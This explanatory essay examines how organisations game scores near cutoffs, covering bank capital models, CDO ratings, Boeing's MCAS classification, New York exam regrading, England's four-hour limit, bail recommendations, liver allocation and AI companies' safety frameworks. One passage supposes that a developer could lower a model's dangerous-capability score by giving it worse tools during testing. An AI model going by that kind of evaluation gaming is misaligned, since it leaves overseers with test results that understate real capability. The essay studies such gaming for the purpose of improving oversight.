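The European Union is introducing the floor in steps, from 50 per cent in 2025 to 72.5 per cent in 2030. American regulators proposed a different remedy in March 2026. The largest banks, which currently calculate their capital requirements in two ways, would use a single calculation that does not rely on their own models for loans, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. Banks would also stop modelling operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures. The capital requirement for operational risk would instead depend on a bank's volume of business, according to OCC (2026), a bulletin from one of the regulators.

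Under the proposal, banks that trade heavily could still use their own models for trading losses. The proposal rejects the output floor for those losses, and other countries may relax their rules in response, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. In May, *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the American decision had left the EU with difficult choices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

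It is too early to say whether the floor has made banks safer. The American proposal would stop banks from scoring most of their own loans, but standard weights are cruder than the banks' scores. Regulators adopted Basel II because crude weights had encouraged banks to choose risky borrowers, and taking the calculation away from banks brings back some of that problem.

### Ratings that the issuer paid for

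Before 2008, banks also sold investments built from mortgages and other debts, and investors relied on a rating agency's score. The agency was a separate company, so this wasn't strictly self-scoring, but the seller chose and paid the agency.

Many of these investments were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool debts and divide the income into slices. Losses reach the lowest slice first and the top slice last, so the top slice can be very safe even if many of the debts are not. An agency's model simulated defaults in the pool and calculated how large the top slice could be while keeping its chance of default below the cutoff for AAA, the best rating. A larger AAA slice made the seller more money because investors accepted a lower return on AAA slices.

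*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses data from one of the three major rating agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Griffin and Tang found that the agency often gave AAA ratings to more of a CDO than its own main model allowed. The working version of the study (Griffin and Tang, 2009) put the average excess at 12.1 per cent of the CDO. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, that share was 42.6 per cent, but the agency rated 69.4 per cent AAA. Where the model allowed about 85 per cent, the agency added almost nothing. The adjustments therefore gave very different CDOs more similar AAA shares.

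An analyst may have good reasons to depart from a model, just as the loan officers who looked closely at borrowers with a score of 619 learned things the score didn't reflect. But Griffin and Tang found that neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments, and that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If the analysts had been adding useful information, those CDOs should have done no worse than the others.

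The agency also applied the wrong cutoff. Until the end of March 2007, only 1.4 per cent of the AAA slices met its published default standard for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA, one grade lower. From about 1 April most new CDOs met the AAA standard exactly, but the agency kept using the looser one when it reviewed older CDOs. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its standards, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average, three grades lower, and worth about 20 per cent less.

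The sellers had free use of the agency's software, so they could predict the model's result before they asked for a rating. If they disagreed with the analysts, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. Investors saw the rating, but not how far it was from the model's result. In 2008 the president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found little beyond a few embarrassing messages in the more than two million emails it examined. Griffin and Tang found the gap by comparing two numbers in the agency's records.

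In 2010 Congress gave the SEC more power to inspect the agencies and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. It also asked the SEC to study a system in which a neutral body would assign an agency to each seller. The SEC did the study but didn't adopt such a system. Sellers still generally choose and pay the agencies that rate them, so the agencies' main incentive to be generous remains.

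### The severity class of MCAS

Aircraft makers have to show that dangerous failures are rare enough. An engineer judges how bad a failure would be, assigns it to a severity class, and looks up the highest probability that American guidance allows for that class.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort or minor injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
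| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

An engineer who classes a failure as major instead of catastrophic therefore loosens the limit by a factor of 10,000. Under a further rule, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the air. It relied on one sensor at a time. After false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

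Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. According to a September 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping and correct it promptly. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed that assumption. The engineers tested it in a simulator by making MCAS activate, but they did not simulate the sensor fault that would trigger it. On the accident flights, the fault also shook the control column and set off several warnings, so the crews had much more to work out than Boeing's test pilots did.

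Boeing's discretion lay in how quickly it assumed pilots would respond. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had relied on pilots responding within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". If Boeing had assumed a response that slow, it could hardly have defended the "major" classification or a design that depended on one sensor. The committee found that Boeing had not given this test result to the FAA.

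Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model and wanted to sell an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. The committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact".

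The FAA was poorly placed to check Boeing's work because it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's control surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the same severity class. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training requirements group about this change.

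The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't overpower the pilots. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. It also lets the FAA approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and bans managers from interfering with them. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had made interference harder but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

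### The case for letting companies do it

Companies usually know the most about what they are scoring. A bank has years of records on its borrowers, and Boeing's engineers understand a flight-control system better than an official who first sees it in an application. A regulator could hire enough specialists to repeat all the work, but they would need the company's data and would take much longer. Delegating the work to the company may make a product safer if it frees officials to concentrate on the hardest questions.

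The banks' record supports part of this defence. Behn and colleagues found that the approved models in Germany were slightly better than those still awaiting approval at predicting which borrowers would default. The banks could rank borrowers by risk, but they reported risk levels that were too low. Capital requirements depend on those levels, so the banks' expertise didn't prevent them from holding too little capital.

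Behn and colleagues doubt that regulators could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would learn which borrowers' risk the official model understated and lend more to them. They expect that simpler rules with less discretion would work better, but they did not test any. They also examined a less flexible version of the German approach, in which banks estimated the chance of default and regulators supplied the other figures, such as the share of a loan lost in a default. Reported risk matched losses better under this version than when banks estimated every figure, but the difference was inconclusive.

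Comparing companies' risk estimates also has a weakness. Plosser and Santos warn that if banks know regulators will compare their estimates, each bank may report what it expects the others to report. The estimates would then agree more closely without becoming more accurate.

The most reliable way to check a company's own risk score is to compare it with later outcomes. German banks' estimates could be compared with thousands of defaults, whereas Boeing's assumption about pilots went uncorrected until two aircraft had crashed. AI developers who test their own models for catastrophic risks are closer to Boeing's position, because they can't wait for a record of catastrophes to show whether their scores were too low.

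## What happens to scores that fall close to a cutoff?

It is hard to prove that a cutoff influenced anyone when one bank underestimates a risk or one aircraft maker picks a lenient severity class. But schools and hospitals score millions of people against the same cutoff, so researchers can examine all the scores near it. If people are adjusting scores to get them past the cutoff, there will be fewer scores than expected just short of it and more than expected just beyond it.

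### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This became known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought such tests could measure achievement well under normal teaching but lost their value when the score became the goal.

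The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem with monetary targets. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. They tended to pick the measure of money that had followed incomes, and hence inflation, most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, generally most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this as the original wording, and the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the law to a paper he presented at its conference in Sydney in July 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good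 measure".

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the law's origin, Goodhart calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He adds that authorities that set a target want to show that people are meeting it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

Both laws describe only tendencies, so we have to count cases to learn how many scores people will corrupt and whether a target might do more good than harm even though some people cheat.

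### Pass marks in schools

From 2002 the No Child Left Behind Act made American states judge schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark. Suppose the mark is 65 and a teacher has time to help only one of three pupils, who are on track to score 35, 62 and 90. Only helping the pupil at 62 is likely to raise the school's pass rate. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) found that some teachers under this kind of pressure concentrated on pupils near the threshold, as Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) report in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. Nobody has falsified anything, since the pupil at 62 may learn more, but the pass rate will rise even if the pupil at 35 learns nothing.

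Jacob and Levitt (2003) found that teachers had falsified scores in roughly 5 per cent of elementary classrooms in Chicago's public schools, and that relatively small changes in incentives strongly affected how often this happened. Most teachers apparently did not cheat, but an official could not have told from a list of scores which ones had.

A state can raise its pass rate by lowering its pass mark, because No Child Left Behind let each state choose its own tests and pass marks. In 2024 Wisconsin's education department lowered the scores needed to reach the higher levels on its state tests. The department argued that the new levels fitted the state's own standards better, while critics said they would hide poor results. The legislature passed a bill to restore the earlier levels, and Governor Tony Evers vetoed it in March 2025. A pass mark is always a judgment about what pupils should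 know, so lowering it isn't necessarily manipulation. Still, the change made pupils appear to have improved between 2023 and 2024 when they had not.

### How bunching reveals altered scores

If nobody interferes with an exam, the number of pupils at each mark changes gradually from one mark to the next, because there is no reason for far more pupils to know enough for a 65 than for a 64. An excess of scores just on the passing side of a cutoff is called bunching, and economists can use its size to estimate how many scores people moved across the cutoff.

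Suppose the rest of the marks lead us to expect 1,000 pupils at every mark from 60 to 65.

| Mark | Pupils expected | Pupils observed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 64 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 65 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

There are 2,000 fewer pupils than expected just below the cutoff and 2,000 more than expected at it. Graders therefore probably raised about 40 per cent of the 5,000 marks that would have fallen just short. We can't tell which pupils they helped, but we can still measure how common the practice is.

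To work out the expected numbers, Dee and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the counts for all the marks except those near a cutoff, and extend it across the gap. Since the shortfall below the cutoff and the excess above it are both imprecise, they take the average:

*marks raised = ½ × (shortfall below the cutoff + excess at or just above it)*

Bunching shows that people responded to the cutoff, but they may not have falsified anything. Mortgage lenders, for example, preferred borrowers with a credit score of 620 to those with 619. To show that scores were falsified, researchers have to rule out other explanations. In New York, pupils could not aim for exactly 65, because only the graders had the chart that converted points into final marks.

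The method also misses anything that raises all scores evenly, such as generous grading of every paper, and it needs a great many scores. An AI company that tests a few models a year will never have enough scores to form a smooth curve, so if one of its models scores 15 against a cutoff of 16, outsiders can't use bunching to judge whether the company was lucky.

### New York's Regents exams

In the 2000s, New York's high school pupils had to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The exams were marked from 0 to 100, and a 65 in each subject earned a Regents Diploma. For older pupils, a 55 was enough for a lesser diploma, which the state was phasing out. Teachers graded their own school's papers. In maths and science, they had to regrade any paper that scored between 60 and 64, which was meant to make the marks more accurate.

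Dee and colleagues studied 1.6 million core exams that pupils in New York City took between 2004 and 2010. They estimate that graders raised about 6 per cent of all marks to reach a cutoff, and 44 per cent of marks within reach of one. Andrews (2016) reported that pupils were five times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

If the second grading had only corrected mistakes, it would have lowered some marks as well as raising others, and the corrections would not have stopped at the cutoff. In maths and science, nearly all the extra marks were exactly 55 or 65. In English, one more point on an essay usually added four to the final mark, so one point could raise a pupil from 61 to the cutoff of 65, but a pupil at 60 needed two. Graders appear to have left more marks of 60 than of 61 unchanged. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important cutoffs,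 but the state graded those centrally, and their marks did not bunch at the cutoffs.

Pressure on schools and teachers does not appear to explain why graders raised marks. In 2001 and 2002, before the federal or city system for rating schools existed, graders raised 60 per cent of the marks within reach of the cutoff. From 2008 to 2010, when both systems were in force, they raised 42 per cent. In a randomised experiment, the city offered some schools up to $3,000 for each unionised staff member if the school met targets that included Regents results. Graders at these schools raised 41 per cent of the marks within reach, compared with 44 per cent at schools without the offer. Dee and colleagues think teachers most likely wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. If so, this was not capture, since the graders had little to gain, but they still got around the cutoff as effectively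 as the self-interested banks had.

This leniency was also uneven. A school near the bottom of the range raised 24 per cent of the marks within reach of a cutoff, and one near the top raised 56 per cent. The practice lasted longest where the same teachers stayed. Among pupils close to a cutoff, graders were less likely to help those who were Black or Hispanic or had poor records of behaviour or attendance. Two pupils with a 62 in the same subject could therefore get different results depending on who graded their papers and what the graders thought of them, which a common exam with a fixed pass mark is supposed to prevent.

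### How New York ended the practice

In February 2011 *The Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the marks, and a state education official acknowledged that the anomalies had been known about for some time. The authorities had been slow to expose them, as Goodhart would have expected. In May the state banned schools from regrading papers that had narrowly failed. It then barred teachers from grading their own pupils' state exams, starting in January 2013, and the city tested central grading at about half of its high schools in June 2012.

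These are the shares of marks within reach of 65 that Dee and colleagues estimate graders raised:

| June exams | Grading rules | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Schools grade and regrade their own papers | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | No regrading | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central grading for the trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central grading for everyone | None detectable | None detectable |

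The ban on regrading removed most of the manipulation, even though the graders, exams and pass mark stayed the same. Central grading removed the rest. The evidence for this is convincing because manipulation disappeared at the schools in the 2012 trial while the other schools carried on much as before. Nobody knows whether central grading would have been enough without the ban, because the city never tried it alone.

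To find out what the raised marks had done for pupils, Dee and colleagues compared pupils near the cutoff with pupils safely above it, before and after the reforms. A raised mark increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also reduced the chance that the pupil would take the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, though this estimate is much less certain. The pupils whose marks graders would previously have raised fell roughly into four groups:

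| What happened without a raised mark | Share of these pupils |
|---|---|
| Retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma | 50% |
| Never passed, and would not have graduated anyway | 23% |
| Never passed, and missed a diploma they would otherwise have earned | 17% |
| Retook the exam, passed and went on to advanced courses | 10% |

The reforms made the marks accurate, but they kept some pupils from getting a diploma and led others to learn more. Dee and colleagues calculate that raising marks had produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year in the city. A study they cite found that cameras in Romanian exam rooms reduced both cheating and the number of poor students who got into college. Whether this is a good trade depends on what a diploma is for, and we can't settle that by grading accurately.

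### England's four-hour limit

From 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the share to 95 per cent in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. By 2011, a hospital that missed the target for the week was fined about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. One medical student wrote that a patient's name lit up on the electronic board after three hours.

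Hospitals found ways around the four-hour limit. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them in time, since the four hours began only when the patient came in. Reported waits had fallen a great deal, but Bevan and Hood warned that without systematic audits nobody could be sure how much of the improvement was real.

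Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used bunching to find out how the four-hour limit affected patients. They had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to official death records. The number of patients leaving rises sharply just before four hours. They could not compare hospitals with and without the limit, because it applied to the whole country and there were no good records from before 2004. Instead, they used visits shorter than three hours and longer than 400 minutes to estimate how long everyone in between would have stayed if there had been no penalty at four hours.

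They found that the limit shortened the stays of patients in that range by an average of 21 minutes, or 8 per cent. Patients who left within four hours only because of the limit left an average of 59 minutes sooner than they otherwise would have.

The evidence suggests that these were mostly real departures rather than false entries. People who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, and Gruber and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of the records. Almost a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12. If altering the times had been easy, these hospitals would surely have altered a few more to avoid the fines.

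The effect on deaths is harder to estimate because some of the patients who leave just before four hours would have left then anyway, while others, who are often sicker, would have stayed longer. Suppose 2 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second would die within 30 days without the limit. If the two groups are the same size, we should expect 3 per cent of all these patients to die without the limit. If only 2.6 per cent die, the limit has probably prevented the deaths of the other 0.4 per cent.

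Gruber and colleagues made this comparison with the real records. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14 per cent. After a year the fall was about 3 per cent, partly because more patients had died by then. They estimate that about 17,800 patients in 2012/13 survived for at least 30 days because of the limit.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that hospitals did not speed up some patients by neglecting those who would have left within three hours. Gruber and colleagues found that when a queue of patients was approaching four hours, new arrivals with complicated problems waited longer, but waits did not jump for new arrivals who were expected to leave early. The second is that staff did not pick healthier patients to move. The patients they moved were about as old as expected and had slightly worse medical histories than expected,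 which would make the estimate too cautious.

A 14 per cent fall in deaths still seems large for 21 minutes, and one might trust its direction more than its size. But deaths fell among patients with strokes, blood infections and breathing problems, for whom faster treatment should matter. Deaths from cancer, which an hour in an emergency department is unlikely to affect, did not change significantly. A later study of more than five million patients in England is also consistent with the finding. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. That is a correlation, and patients who wait that long may differ in other ways.

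The limit also led doctors to make some decisions just to meet it. Patients near the limit became 4.6 percentage points, or 12 per cent, more likely to be admitted to a ward. The extra patients received little treatment, so many of them were probably admitted just to stop the clock. The government still paid for these admissions, and the cost of a patient's care over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent. Gruber and colleagues estimated that each extra year of life cost about $43,000, close to what Britain's health service normally accepts. They also checked whether the admissions, rather than the shorter waits, could have saved the lives. On days when the wards were full, hospitals admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about the same amount. Deaths also fell most among patients with the diagnoses for which waits had shortened most.

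### When a target changes more than the record

Larger penalties don't explain why the hospital limit did more good than the Regents cutoff. Teachers altered marks even though they had almost nothing to gain, while hospitals that faced fines and dismissals mostly did move patients.

How easily the record could be changed mattered more. A Regents grader, acting alone, could turn a fail into a pass by adding a point to an essay and call it a matter of opinion. Receptionists, nurses and ward staff all see an emergency patient arrive and leave. But hospitals could control when the clock started, and they delayed it by leaving patients in ambulances. New York made its marks reliable by using graders who didn't know the pupils and couldn't go back to a paper after seeing the total.

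The other difference is whether reaching the cutoff is worth anything in itself. A stroke patient benefits from seeing a specialist an hour sooner, even if the doctor was only thinking about the target. A pupil whose 62 becomes a 65 knows no more history than before. When a score is only a sign of what people care about, someone can change the score without changing the thing itself. Most AI capability tests are closer to the exam in this respect. A developer could lower a model's score on the simulated network from 17 steps to 15 by giving it worse tools during the test, but the model would be just as useful to criminals who gave it better ones.

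The graders in New York may have been right that some pupils with a 62 deserved to graduate. An exam mark depends partly on luck, and it can't show whether a pupil was ill or had a bad day. But the state could have lowered the pass mark for everyone, or let schools apply for exceptions, as doctors can for transplant patients whose scores understate how ill they are. Schools would have had to give a reason for each exception, and someone could have asked why they hadn't requested one for other pupils.

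## What happens when officials may overrule the number?

New York's graders altered marks partly because they had no lawful way to make an exception. Kentucky judges setting bail were allowed to override a defendant's risk score openly, without changing it. American judges have overridden enough scores for researchers to study how often they do so, whom it affects, and whether their judgment is better than the score.

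### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must first post money, which many defendants can't afford. Kentucky has used a score to help judges decide since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Under the version in force from March 2011, a court employee answered twelve yes-or-no questions about the defendant and added up the points, for a total between 0 and 24. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a past conviction for a violent crime added 1. A total of 5 or less meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 or more high risk. The employee then phoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the total. The judge decided within a few minutes.

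In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges require no money from low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the no-money recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

About 90 per cent of cases in Kentucky had a low or moderate score, but judges had released only about 32 per cent without money bail before the law. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a state wanting to recommend release at the existing rate would have set the cutoff at 4. Kentucky's legislature could have used either cutoff with the same score, and it chose 14 because it wanted judges to be more lenient.

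Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points after the law, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she told The Intercept (2020). Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge in Kentucky overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

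Kentucky switched to a different score in July 2013, so habit may not explain the whole decline. Still, giving a reason aloud takes a judge very little effort, and probably even less after a few hundred calls.

### Why judges followed the recommendation at all

Before the law, judges could already hear a defendant's risk level. If the recommendation had only provided information about risk, it should not have changed their decisions. Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to test whether the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

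The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a base of 31 per cent. So even in these first two years, judges required money or ordered detention in about half of the cases where the law recommended release.

The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had ignored, so Albright had to separate the effect of that change from the effect of the recommendation. Defendants with scores of 13 and 14 are much alike, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. Before the law, scoring 13 instead of 14 raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the difference was 12.7 points. Only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 got such a release, so the extra 6.2 points are an increase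 of about 40 per cent. After allowing for judges who had ignored the risk level, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised the chance of such a release by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases.

The release rate also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero, even though judges hardly needed the state's help to see that these defendants were low risk.

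Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature. A judge looks foolish if a released defendant commits another crime, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to be harsh, which the legislature weakened by recommending release. Porter gives a similar account of why officials use numbers to protect themselves.

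*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studies judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Defendants' pretrial misconduct changed little, so following the recommendations seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

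Whoever writes a recommendation has considerable power if it can shift decisions that officials are free to make differently. Albright cites a study by Hausman of the American immigration enforcement agency, where release rates halved after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency also changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. But somebody who wanted more detention could have made these changes without having to persuade each officer.

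### One recommendation, many judges

In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that judges released similar shares of Black and white defendants without money bail before the law. Among defendants with low or moderate risk, the recommendation then raised that share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 points less likely to be released without money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

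Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges making more exceptions for Black defendants. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response to the law was about 4 points weaker, compared with an average response of 15. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection. This is uncertain because the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

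A judge could therefore treat every defendant consistently and still contribute to a gap across the state. An official who read that judge's reasons one by one would find nothing wrong, and would see the pattern only by comparing courts.

### When does an override help?

One argument for keeping overrides is that every score leaves something out, as loan officers found when they checked borrowers with a score of 619. A test can also break, or be used on a case its designers didn't anticipate, and a rule without exceptions would then force people to act on a number they know is wrong.

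Overrides help only if the person making them is right more often than the score in the cases they pick. Suppose a score gives the right answer in 80 cases out of 100, and a judge overrides 20 of them at random. On average, the judge will correct 4 mistakes and make 16 new ones, which leaves 68 right answers. A judge with good private information might correct 14 mistakes and make 6, which gives 88. If all mistakes are equally bad, the judge has to be right in more than half of the overrides to improve on the score.

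*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These better judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked more than the others did, and to have reacted less to shocking recent events.

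A court system that banned overrides would lose the good ones but would probably still gain overall. It could do better by finding out which judges belong to the 10 per cent. To do that, it would have to record each override and what the defendant did next, and estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts have enough cases to attempt this, but an AI company that overrides its own threshold once every two years has too few to learn this way whether its executives make good overrides.

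### Livers and intensive care

Doctors who compete for donated livers have worked with both a score they could manipulate and a score with official exceptions. In the 2000s, about 6,000 Americans a year received a liver transplant and more than 2,000 died waiting for one. The aim throughout was to treat the sickest patients first. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all others in their area. Beyond that, the order depended on a rough clinical score and time on the waiting list. Parts of the score were matters of opinion, such as how much fluid had collected in the patient's abdomen.

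A hospital could therefore move a patient up the list by putting them in intensive care. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) recounts the best-known case, at the University of Illinois. Some patients who were supposedly in intensive care spent weekends at home. One played a clown at a blood drive, and another was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university eventually paid a $2 million fine.

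The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that matches organs with patients, stopped counting intensive care because of this abuse, as the economist James Schummer told Kellogg Insight. It ranked most patients instead by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which in its 2002 form used three blood tests:

*MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43*

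Bilirubin builds up in the blood when the liver is failing, creatinine builds up when the kidneys are failing, and the INR rises as the blood takes longer to clot. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, a creatinine of 1.5 and an INR of 1.2 scores about 17. The scale stops at 40, and patients with higher scores come first. A hospital can't raise any of these values by moving the patient to another ward.

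After the change, the share of patients in intensive care at the time of their transplant fell by roughly half. The average patient was, if anything, slightly sicker than before, so better health can't explain the fall. Snyder found that intensive-care use dropped most in areas where several transplant centres competed for the same livers, and that the share of relatively healthy patients in intensive care also dropped most there. A centre with no local rivals had gained little from the trick. Some estimates are not statistically significant, but researchers had found a similar pattern in heart transplants. Heart patients were more often listed in the most urgent category where more centres competed, until a 1999 reform made that category less subjective.

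Snyder found no evidence that the manipulation had sent livers to the wrong patients. Each centre apparently put its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the centres' efforts largely cancelled out. But they wasted intensive-care beds, and no centre could safely stop while its rivals continued. The new score ended this contest because it no longer counted whether a patient was in intensive care, which the centres controlled.

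### How the exceptions grew

MELD measures how badly the liver is working, but a patient may need a transplant for other reasons. Someone with a small liver cancer can have good blood tests and a score of 10, but may lose the chance of a successful transplant if the tumour grows. Doctors could therefore ask for exception points, which gave such a patient a higher score than the formula did.

These requests gave doctors back some of the discretion they had lost over beds. Eleven regional boards reviewed them, and regions had their own agreements about what deserved an exception. Board members were mostly transplant doctors from the same region, so they were judging requests from colleagues who might later judge theirs. For common conditions, exception scores also rose every three months, which doctors called an elevator. A cancer patient who started at 22 could reach 28 after six months, even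 if the patient's blood tests had not changed. Exceptions became a second route to the top of the list, and patients ranked only by their blood tests had to compete with patients who had exceptions.

In May 2019 the national transplant network replaced the eleven regional boards with one National Liver Review Board. OPTN (2019), the network's notice of the change, describes three specialist panels, for adults with liver cancer, adults with other conditions, and children. The change ended the regional agreements and gave reviewers common guidance. According to OPTN (2022), the new policy also set more of the exception scores by rule and ended the "elevator", the scheduled increases in patients' exception scores.

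The network now tied exception points to the median score at which patients were receiving transplants. If the median was 28, a typical adult with liver cancer would get 25, three points below it. An exception could still help a patient whose blood tests were misleading, but that patient could no longer move ahead of others whose livers were failing faster just by waiting.

Foutz, Noreen and colleagues (2022) report in *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board* that after the board was introduced, a smaller share of transplants went to patients with exceptions, while the transplant rate for other patients rose. The two groups' dropout rates from the waiting list also became more similar. The pandemic began and new rules on how far livers could travel took effect during the same 18 months, so the board may not have caused all of these changes.

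More requests also received automatic approval, and reviewers settled the rest faster. The network still controlled the automatic approvals, because it had turned recurring exceptions into rules with stated conditions. Reviewers could then spend their time on cases nobody had foreseen, where exceptions to a score are most needed.

### Escape clauses in AI policies

AI companies' safety policies leave them much more freedom than transplant doctors have. Researchers at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent,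 so much of the shortfall comes from lacking commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

The study found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause can comply by briefly considering one and then continuing development. Such wording makes an override unnecessary, because nearly every outcome already complies with the policy.

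The policies are also unclear about who makes the final decision and who can veto it. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Kentucky's law at least identified the person who could depart from the recommendation. If a company doesn't identify that person, employees who think a release breaks the policy may not know who has to approve it or whether anyone did.

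Some companies weakened their commitments without a clear justification when they revised their policies. The study doesn't assume bad faith, and a company may have learned that an earlier promise was foolish. But without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company was correcting a mistake or weakening a sound commitment.

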